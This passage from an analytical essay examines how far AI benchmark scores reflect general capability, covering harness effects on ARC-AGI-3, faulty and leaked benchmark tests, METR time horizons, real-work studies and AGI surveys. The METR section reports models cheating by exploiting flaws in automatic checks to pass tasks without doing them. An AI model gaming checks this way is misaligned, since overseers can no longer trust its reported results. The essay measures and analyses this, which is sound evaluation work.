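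| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article in The Next Web, emphasised that Astra did better with the adapter but no reasoning than at maximum effort without the adapter. The article also corrected The Next Web's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

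OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had reached the limit of what the test could measure, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later say artificial general intelligence (AGI) was created around the time of this model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him alongside critics who thought the headline score depended too much on the software around the model. ARC Prize called Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but declined to call it AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. It now publishes both scores.

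ARC Prize also admitted that it had wrongly predicted AI systems would need many more moves than people even when they won. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. It kept notes from turn to turn in a shorthand it had invented for objects, rules and plans. But the 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game.

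OpenAI has the better argument about what the model can do. People who play the games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a test that removes this memory from a model does not compare the two fairly. ARC Prize's experiment with special harnesses is not evidence against the adapter either, because the adapter contains no strategy for any game. But ARC Prize is right that adapters make it harder to compare companies. Faisal reports that on the standard harness in December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 70.3. With an adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100. ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7 without naming the harness. That is probably an adapter score, so the order of the two companies seems to depend on the software.

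Even in the strictest comparison, scores rose from 0.5 per cent in March to 81.2 per cent by December, though the models' designs are secret.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Programming benchmarks have a different problem, because they rely on automatic tests to decide whether a solution works. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from open-source software. The model edits the code to fix a bug, and its solution passes if it satisfies the tests that the software's developers wrote for their own fix. "Verified" refers to a 2024 check by human programmers that was meant to remove unfair tasks.

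OpenAI audited it again in February 2026, examining 138 tasks that its models often failed. It found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Some tests required details that the task description did not mention, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. OpenAI also found that leading models, including its own, had seen some of the tasks in training and could reproduce parts of the official fixes.

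The two faults push scores in opposite directions. About 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, are faulty, so a model that wrote only correct and original fixes would score around 84 per cent. The record at the time was about 81 per cent, and it had risen only six points in half a year. This slowdown could have been mistaken for a stall in AI, when much of it came from the test. A model that scored well above 84 per cent would probably have remembered some of the answers.

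OpenAI stopped using the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set built partly from code that is less likely to appear in training data. In the same review, OpenAI found leaks in SWE-bench Pro too, but they were fewer and less serious. Showing that its tests are fair still takes the same slow reading by programmers that exposed flaws in the older set.

In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, fixing errors in 42 per cent of them. If even a quarter of those errors were wrong answers in the key, a system that answered every problem correctly would have scored no more than about 90 per cent on the old version. OpenAI reports 98 per cent for Astra on the hardest tier. OpenAI had also paid for much of the benchmark and had access to many of its problems, so its scores are less independent than those of a company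 that had never seen them.

To test for leaked questions, Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new word problems that match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, in difficulty and style (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Several families of models did worse on the new problems, and models that were better at reproducing the old questions word for word tended to lose more. The strongest models of the time lost almost nothing, so contamination raised some models' scores but explained little of the progress at the top.

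### Why scores rise together

Despite these faults, a model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at programming and science questions too. AI scores on different benchmarks correlate to a surprising extent, as human test scores do, at least on the benchmarks that developers commonly report.

Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index on this pattern, using a method from exam design called item response theory. Each model gets one number for its capability. Each benchmark gets one number for its difficulty and another, k, for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted score is:

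score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and k is 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should score 27 per cent, one at 150 should score 73 per cent and one at 160 should score 88 per cent. Epoch's software searches for the numbers that best fit all the known scores at once, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The method can compare two models that never took the same test if other models link the tests they did take. It also handles saturation, because an easy benchmark hardly affects the estimate for a model that scores near 100 per cent on it.

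If benchmarks measured unrelated skills, a single number could not fit a model's results on so many of them. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch's Greg Burnham (2025) checked how much that number leaves out. One shared pattern explained more of the differences between models than any other. A second, much weaker pattern distinguished models that were good at using tools over many steps but worse at vision and mathematics, particularly Anthropic's Claude models.

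A shared factor has several possible causes, however. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Newer models likewise have more compute, better data and more reinforcement learning on every subject that developers care about, which would make scores rise together even if skill in one subject did not improve skill in another. Developers also try to do well on most of the benchmarks in the index, so it provides little evidence about skills that nobody is targeting.

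The index also can't reveal a weakness that all its models share, and this limitation matters more for architecture. Correlations come from differences between models, so a weakness inherited from a common design would lower every score together without showing up in the correlations. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with a limit shared by the whole family.

Models with similar scores on some benchmarks can score very differently on an unfamiliar kind of task, as ARC-AGI shows. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 both scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-5.6 was slightly ahead on ARC-AGI-2, with 92.5 per cent against 90.4. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, nearly four times as much as GPT-5.6, a gap that the scores on the two older puzzle sets did not predict. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited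 stronger logical reasoning. Part of the gap may instead come from the harness, which OpenAI showed was holding its model back.

### Hours of human work

Benchmark percentages have no natural unit. METR tried to supply one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collect software tasks and record or estimate how long each takes a skilled person. They run a model on every task several times and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half, so a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon measures human working time, so the model may finish those tasks in ten minutes, and it may still fail some tasks that take a person five minutes.

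The measure doesn't saturate at 100 per cent, but it is limited by the length of the available tasks. In May 2026 METR said that its current set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because too few of its tasks are that long. In June it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11 hours when it counted runs in which the model had cheated as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Cheating here means passing the automatic check without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the check.

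A made-up example shows how a scoring choice can change the result so much. Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, and the longest tasks in the set take 16 hours. If it completes 45 per cent of those, the fitted curve falls to 50 per cent at about 11 hours, which is the headline figure. If it completes 67 per cent, the curve is still above 50 per cent at 16 hours, and extending it puts the headline figure at about 290 hours, 26 times as long.

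Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model may have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR regards neither figure as robust. Its longer series, in which horizons grew from minutes to hours over several years, is much stronger evidence of progress, because cheating and the shortage of long tasks mattered less when horizons were short. All the tasks are software work with a clear test of success, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace a person for a working day.

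### Which inferences hold up

The best evidence that benchmark scores can be trusted for ranking comes from ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test pictures by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, so the published scores had overstated how well the networks would do on new pictures. But although the whole field had competed on the old test set for years, the ranking of the networks hardly changed, and each point gained on the old set corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one.

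Comparing models on tasks similar to those in the test is therefore fairly safe, provided that the harness is the same and the gap between their scores is bigger than the noise. Absolute scores are less reliable. Faulty tests or a harness that loses earlier context can make them too low, leaks can make them too high, and only an audit can measure how much of each problem there is.

A higher place on Epoch's index is a good reason to expect a better result on the next exam-style benchmark, but a weaker reason to expect one on a new kind of task. In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to infer an unstated goal, and GPT-6.2 Astra does this perfectly with an adapter. Yet Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative feedback on the same model and finds that it struggles to work out what its users want. His impression is informal, but users' wishes, unlike the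 games, often have no single right answer.

Benchmark scores are least useful for predicting how far an architecture can go. Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, even as developers made them far larger. The limit was in how people trained and used the networks, though a sceptic in 2023 could reasonably have blamed the Transformer. Scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, without a new architecture, and ARC Prize wrote in its launch paper for ARC-AGI-3 that models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1.

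High scores don't reveal an architecture's ceiling either, because a saturated test cannot distinguish a design that has reached its limit from one that can still improve a lot. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and, according to Faisal, wants it to require new ideas rather than known ones. If today's models fail it at first, that will reveal little about their architecture, because ARC Prize chooses tasks that they fail. Continued failure after several years of better training and larger budgets would be more informative, especially if a network with a different design succeeded.

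## Evidence from real work and unfamiliar problems

Benchmark makers need answers that a computer or a grader can check, so they leave out much of what people do for a living. Studies of paid work and open research questions show how high-scoring systems manage without that simplification. A system that does well on tests and badly at work may have one of three problems:

- Missing ability: it cannot do the work, however much help it gets.
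- Missing access or context: it could do the work, but it lacks a tool, a file, the answer to a question or a sense of how the people involved like things done.
- Slow adoption: it could do the work now, but people have not yet changed their routines to use it.

A model's failure would mean that its scores had overstated general intelligence only if the model lacked ability, rather than something else it needed, such as information. However, a capable person who lacks information usually asks for it. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by giving the same model whatever it lacked, but few studies do this. Most studies also tested models that were several releases old by the end of 2026, so their results probably understate what current systems can do.

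### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark with the faulty tests, accepts any bug fix that passes its automatic checks. In real software projects, maintainers read each proposed change and decide whether to include it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects judged 296 fixes by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

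Maintainers can disagree about style, so they also judged 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. They approved 68 per cent of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34 per cent approval scores 50. On this scale, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the models' fixes that passed the tests.

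This gap is large, but the worry is about rising scores, so the trend matters more. Scores from the automatic tests rose about 10 points a year faster than scores from the maintainers (standard error 5.5). When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4 points a year (standard error 12), which is no evidence of a difference. The benchmark exaggerated how useful the models were, but the maintainers' scores also rose.

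The type of failure changed too. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the approval rate hardly moved, but many fixes that would have failed the tests now worked, and their only fault was poor style. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly improved the style.

Slow adoption cannot explain these results, because the maintainers judged the code directly, but missing context might. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually revise a fix after the maintainer's comments. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the remaining problems and does not claim to have found a limit on the models' ability. Giving the models the maintainers' comments and another attempt would test this explanation. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any fix that failed the tests. It checked 27 bugs and found one exception, but OpenAI's audit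 found far more faulty tests among the hardest tasks, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

The newest model in the study dates from autumn 2025, and the fixes were small, about 17 lines on average. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 harder tasks whose human solutions were more than 500 lines long. The model passed the tests on 38 per cent of them, but none of the solutions METR reviewed was ready to use. METR's staff estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair each one.

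### Whole projects and whole afternoons

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on complete freelance projects. The researchers collected 240 projects, worth $600 each on average, from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human graders compare the agent's work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

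| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

These rates come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the project counts are calculated from them. The Decoder gives Fable 5 a slightly higher rate of 16.1 per cent. The top rate rose sixfold in about eight months, so the models have improved at this work as well as at exams, but Fable 5 still failed to match the professional on about five projects in six.

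Part of the rise comes from software, because the Center for AI Safety gave the last three models in the table a stronger harness than the earlier ones had. An agent may fail a project because it has no good way to open a certain type of file or because it cannot design a decent floor plan, and a single score does not distinguish the two. Running Opus 4.6 again with the newer harness would show how much of the gain came from the harness. Fable 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model.

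*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) tests whether agents can finish 108 long tasks on a desktop computer. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Agents need more than 250 steps per task on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version, and most tasks require them to carry information between at least two programs or websites.

The designers score each task in two ways. Partial accuracy gives credit for each piece of the work, and binary accuracy counts only tasks with a perfect score. An agent that did 60 per cent of every task would score 60 on the partial measure and zero on the binary one. The fairer measure depends on the work. A spreadsheet with most of its columns filled in can save someone an hour, but an expense claim that the agent never submits is of little use.

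An agent is much less likely to complete a long task than a short one, even if its skill at each step is the same. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and one mistake ruins the task, an agent will finish 74 per cent of 30-step tasks but only 8 per cent of 250-step tasks. At 99.9 per cent per step, it would finish 78 per cent of the 250-step tasks. Agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so real results are less extreme, but a low completion rate may still reflect small, frequent slips by an agent that understands the task.

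The harness matters here too. In the main official tests, agents can only click and type on the screen, as a person would. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes software that also lets the agent run typed commands on the same computer, so it can inspect files directly. Testing one model both ways would measure how much the restricted access reduces its performance. In that project's tests, however, the simulated user who answers the agent's questions and the automatic grader both run on the same model as the agent, so they may make the same mistakes.

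### More code and few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how programmers' work changed when they adopted AI tools. They used AI usage records and data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers before and after they adopted a tool with similar developers who had not adopted it. Commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history, rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete a line of code. The cumulative rise reached 140 per cent with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180 per cent with agents that work alone.

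According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the same developers started only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases (finished versions that other people can use). In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

They attribute the pattern to the parts of the job that people still do, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other, and at zero they would be like left and right shoes. In the formula that economists usually use, with equal weights chosen here for illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

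output = (0.5 × AI work^(−3) + 0.5 × human work^(−3))^(−1/3)

If AI work rises 180 per cent, from 1 to 2.8, and human work stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. Even infinite AI work would raise output only to 1.26. So a perfect code-writing machine would raise output barely more than the 2026 tools did, unless it also took over some of the human work or people did more of it.

The 30 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how capable the models are. The study covers people who had already adopted the tools, so the figure does not reflect reluctance to try them. But it does not show whether people kept doing the checking and planning themselves because AI did these tasks badly, because it lacked information about the project, or because teams had not yet reorganised. The usage figures may also reflect the limited time people have for apps. The 180 per cent figure may exaggerate the extra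 work done, since agents may save their changes more often than people do.

### Research questions without an answer key

Research is a harder test of generality because nobody knows the answer in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tried to run such a test using "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent could not have seen the paper in training, and the graders knew the subject better than an outside reviewer would.

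They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

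Of all the studies of work, this one comes closest to isolating a lack of ability, because adoption plays no part and the agents had plenty of time and computing power. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and authors who have spent months on one approach may undervalue a different one. The agents also worked alone, whereas a new doctoral student with the same question would talk to a supervisor every week. Kirgis and colleagues call their evidence early. AI companies report more optimistic results from their own measurements of automated research.

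AI has done much better on open problems in mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that by July AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own, for example on the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. Because a few successes do not show how often a system succeeds, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems the same 68 unsolved conjectures from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős.

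Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the 68 from 652 still open in August 2026. He chose problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The AI must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Each system gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It can't use the internet but can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

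GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, a score of 3 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 between them, many in one large release of proofs by OpenAI. Those solutions came under no common rules, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from a better model and how much from extra attempts or money. But the 3 per cent score in the benchmark's first weeks was clearly a poor guide to what AI would do with the same problems two months later.

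### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model that it has not made public. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the results into 372 families. That is roughly one family for every eleven problems, although OpenAI left out results that it considered too minor. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science. Mathematicians had not confirmed the proof at the time.

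Checking has gone slowly. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* says that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Infobae's article, from late November, says that about 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean. Human readers have to check the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be correct or fixable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

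A proof in Lean is very strong evidence that the argument is valid. It does not show that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians had in mind, so Bloom reviewed the statements that Epoch's software had translated into Lean. It also does not show that the result is interesting. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the manuscripts as AI junk, while Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, noticed that the ones he read cited other people's work better.

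Outsiders also cannot tell how independently the model worked, because OpenAI did not publish its prompts. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had proposed some of the questions itself because they were so specific. Sutherland wants the company to release the problems the model failed to solve. In September, OpenAI had announced that the same model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused the company of gaining access to their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

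Even if a few dozen of the manuscripts turn out to be wrong, the rest are hard to explain as memorised answers, since no answers existed. This counts heavily against the view that rising mathematics scores reflected only leaks and practice on similar questions. It is weaker evidence of generality, because a conjecture in mathematics is a well-structured problem in Simon's sense. The two NeurIPS questions were ill-structured, since the agents first had to decide what would count as a good answer. Opus 4.8 is an older model from another company, though, so the contrast in results may partly reflect the difference between models.

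### How much practice a skill takes

Chollet regards intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, which is separate from how much it can do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that models have become much better learners in the past few years. He thinks they have mainly had more and better data. He assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 210 million words over 18 years of 16-hour days. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At 45 trillion, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had about 200,000 times as much text as an 18-year-old. The gap reaches a million-fold only near the top of Patel's range.

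Ilya Sutskever made a related argument in a November 2025 interview with Patel, saying that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every standard technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well in competitions, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. Poor generalisation would explain why a model can do brilliantly on a benchmark and then make elementary mistakes at work, but Sutskever offered only an analogy and had no measurements.

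One objection is that the brain is simply a much larger network, with perhaps 100 trillion connections against Patel's guess of 5 trillion weights for a leading model, and that larger networks need less data. Patel answers with the scaling law that the Chinchilla researchers fitted:

loss = floor + A / weights^0.34 + B / tokens^0.28

When a developer divides compute optimally between weights and tokens, the weights term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the size of the tokens term. An infinitely large network would have no weights term, so the tokens term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. The network could then train on 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less text. Patel puts the saving at roughly tenfold, which is far smaller than the gap he wants to explain.

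Some readers of Patel's essay objected to his yardstick, which is how much text a person or a language model needs to reach a given loss. One called it unfair because people would do far worse than a language model at predicting the next token. Another noted that a small fall in loss might bring a large gain in how fast a model learns new tasks. Both thought that learning within a conversation might be the better comparison. O'Neill, in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts Patel's number but objects that it is "measuring the wrong loop".

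*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on LessWrong, argues the other side in more detail. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. The post cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple computer game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and monsters. Players took over 20 minutes to finish the redrawn game, compared with under 2 minutes for the original, so much of their apparent speed at learning it had come from what they already knew. Likewise, a trained language model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example.

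Patel anticipated part of this. Even if pretraining only gives a model what evolution and childhood give a person, an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language, whereas developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill they want a trained model to have. That argument is stronger than the million-fold figure because it compares learners who already know a lot. But it describes what companies do to get reliable performance, not the minimum a model would need. A new employee also keeps what they learn on the job, while a model loses what it picks up in a conversation unless someone trains it further.

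Patel accepts that inefficient learning may matter little for common office tasks. In *The next paradigm*, he gives building a business and winning court cases as counter-examples. Nobody can simulate these in a data centre, and their results may take years to arrive.

The gap could come from how developers train the Transformer, so this evidence doesn't show that the architecture is at fault. The LessWrong post describes Dreamer 4, a Transformer that learned to predict what happens next in recordings of the game Minecraft and then practised inside its own predictions. It learned to obtain diamonds, a long task, without playing the real game during training, and did better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. Most of the post's proposed remedies, including this one, need more computation for each real example.

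Steven Byrnes, who attributes most algorithmic progress since 2018 to the Transformer, disputed the post's conclusion in its comments. He argued that no existing general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. The post's author agreed that some ideas were still missing, but thought there was a 60 per cent chance that a vastly larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

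## Surveys and forecasts of a decades-long stall

Byrnes and the LessWrong post draw on the same experiments but disagree about how many ideas are missing. Planners can't wait for agreement, so they often rely on surveys and forecasts. Most of these ask when general intelligence will arrive, and very few ask whether the present architecture can get there. The answer to one is a poor guide to the other, because a researcher may think the field needs a breakthrough and also expect it within two years.

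### The 76 per cent

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, in which 76 per cent answered that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI). The society surveyed its wider community for a report on the state of the field, which 24 experienced researchers chosen by its president, Francesca Rossi, wrote between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The survey received 475 responses, 67 per cent of them from academics and 19 per cent from corporate researchers, and about a fifth of the respondents were students (AAAI, 2025).

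The 76 per cent is probably a share of fewer than 475 people, because AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 per cent chose reasoning, and 31 per cent chose robots and other systems with bodies. The chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* reports that 36 per cent answered its questions, so its finding that 79 per cent saw a mismatch between the perception of AI and the reality rests on about 171 people. If a third of the sample answered the AGI questions, the 76 per cent who were sceptical amount to about 120 people. Those who chose these questions may also hold stronger views on AGI than everyone else.

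Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the question as being about scaling up large language models, which is narrower than the survey's wording, "current AI approaches". Even the original wording leaves open what "scaling up" includes. Someone who expects AGI to come from a Transformer plus much more reinforcement learning could reasonably answer "unlikely", because they count the reinforcement learning as a change of method. One respondent may also mean 3 per cent by "unlikely" and another 25. The result is good evidence that most of the academics who answered doubted that size alone would be enough, but it does not show that they expected the field to be stuck for decades.

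According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel's reasons for doubt included weak long-term planning, the lack of humanlike memory for past events, and the inability to learn continuously. The last of these is at least partly architectural, because a language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. About 62 per cent of those who answered AAAI's reasoning questions thought that symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. It is hard to judge whether that opinion still holds up, because a language model that writes a proof and has Lean check it already combines neural and symbolic techniques, and there is no agreed way to measure the proportions.

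Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise the report, told Live Science that the large feedforward circuits trained by current methods are a poor way to represent some concepts. In these networks, the signal passes through a fixed number of steps in one direction. A short program with a loop can add numbers of any length, for example, but a circuit needs extra parts for every extra digit. Russell argues that the circuits must be enormous to represent such concepts even roughly, so they need a lot of data and still have gaps. He thinks this is why ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs.

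Russell's argument applies best to a single pass through the network. A reasoning model feeds each token it writes back into itself, so the fixed circuit runs thousands of times in a kind of loop and can carry intermediate results from one run to the next. But the model still has to learn from data when and how to use that loop, so his complaint about gaps may still hold even if his complaint about fixed depth doesn't. Live Science's article also reported that models seemed to be stagnating and that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had never appeared. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and several successors.

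### Dates for general intelligence

The research group AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, questioning published AI researchers since 2016. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when every occupation could be fully automated. The figures below are the years by which respondents, taken together, gave each a 50 per cent chance of happening.

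| Survey year | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | not given here |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 results, which come from 2,778 respondents. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio, describes the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at one of six leading venues, and about 10 per cent replied. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. It suspects that researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

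The dates in the two columns should be close, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could do every job. Yet the 2024 respondents put the every-job milestone 56 years after the every-task one, and AI Impacts does not know why. Some of the gap may come from the phrasing, but a gap this large between two near-equivalent questions means that neither date deserves much weight. The change over time is a bit more informative. The expected wait for the every-task milestone fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, and most of the drop came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared.

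In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a more careful question to a different group. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who predicted accurately in earlier tournaments. The institute asked whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

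The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three-quarters before 2065. People often quote the 2050 figure without that condition. Multiplying these probabilities by 0.8 gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people. Still, the panel seems to think it more likely than not that AGI, so defined, will not exist in 2050. The superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

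Those numbers are consistent with a long wait, but they aren't forecasts of a stall in architecture. A system could transform office work without beating a senior professional in every occupation, which is a very high bar. A forecaster could also expect new architectures every few years and still think that none will meet that bar.

The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, using the length of software task that models would complete 80 per cent of the time, a stricter version of the measure based on 50 per cent success. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and thought it an even bet that 8 hours would arrive by 2030. These forecasts imply a doubling about every seven months until the end of 2026, and then only every two and a half to three years. Anyone who held both views was forecasting a sharp slowdown from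 2027, because the earlier pace would have brought 8 hours in the autumn of that year. Nobody asked the panel to explain this, so it might reflect a belief that the trend will slow or just general caution about distant round numbers.

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from its users, gives earlier dates. The post *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* puts its community at 25 per cent by 2029 and 50 per cent by 2033, as of February 2026 and with about 2,000 forecasters. The post's own table is a warning about second-hand numbers, because it gives 2040 as the median of the survey with 2,778 respondents, whereas Grace and colleagues report 2047 or 2116, depending on the question. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, found that changing the framing of a question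 can move its answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. (Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

Survey design can also hide the view that progress will stall. In 2025 the institute's panel had to choose which of several scenarios best matched the progress they expected by 2030. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) objected that even the slowest scenario was nearly AGI or AGI outright, leaving no option for respondents who expected a stall. This is slightly overstated, since the slow scenario included factory robots that could manage only repetitive tasks needing little adaptability. But the complaint is fair, because sceptics who chose the slow scenario would be endorsing much more progress than they expected.

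### How earlier forecasts fared

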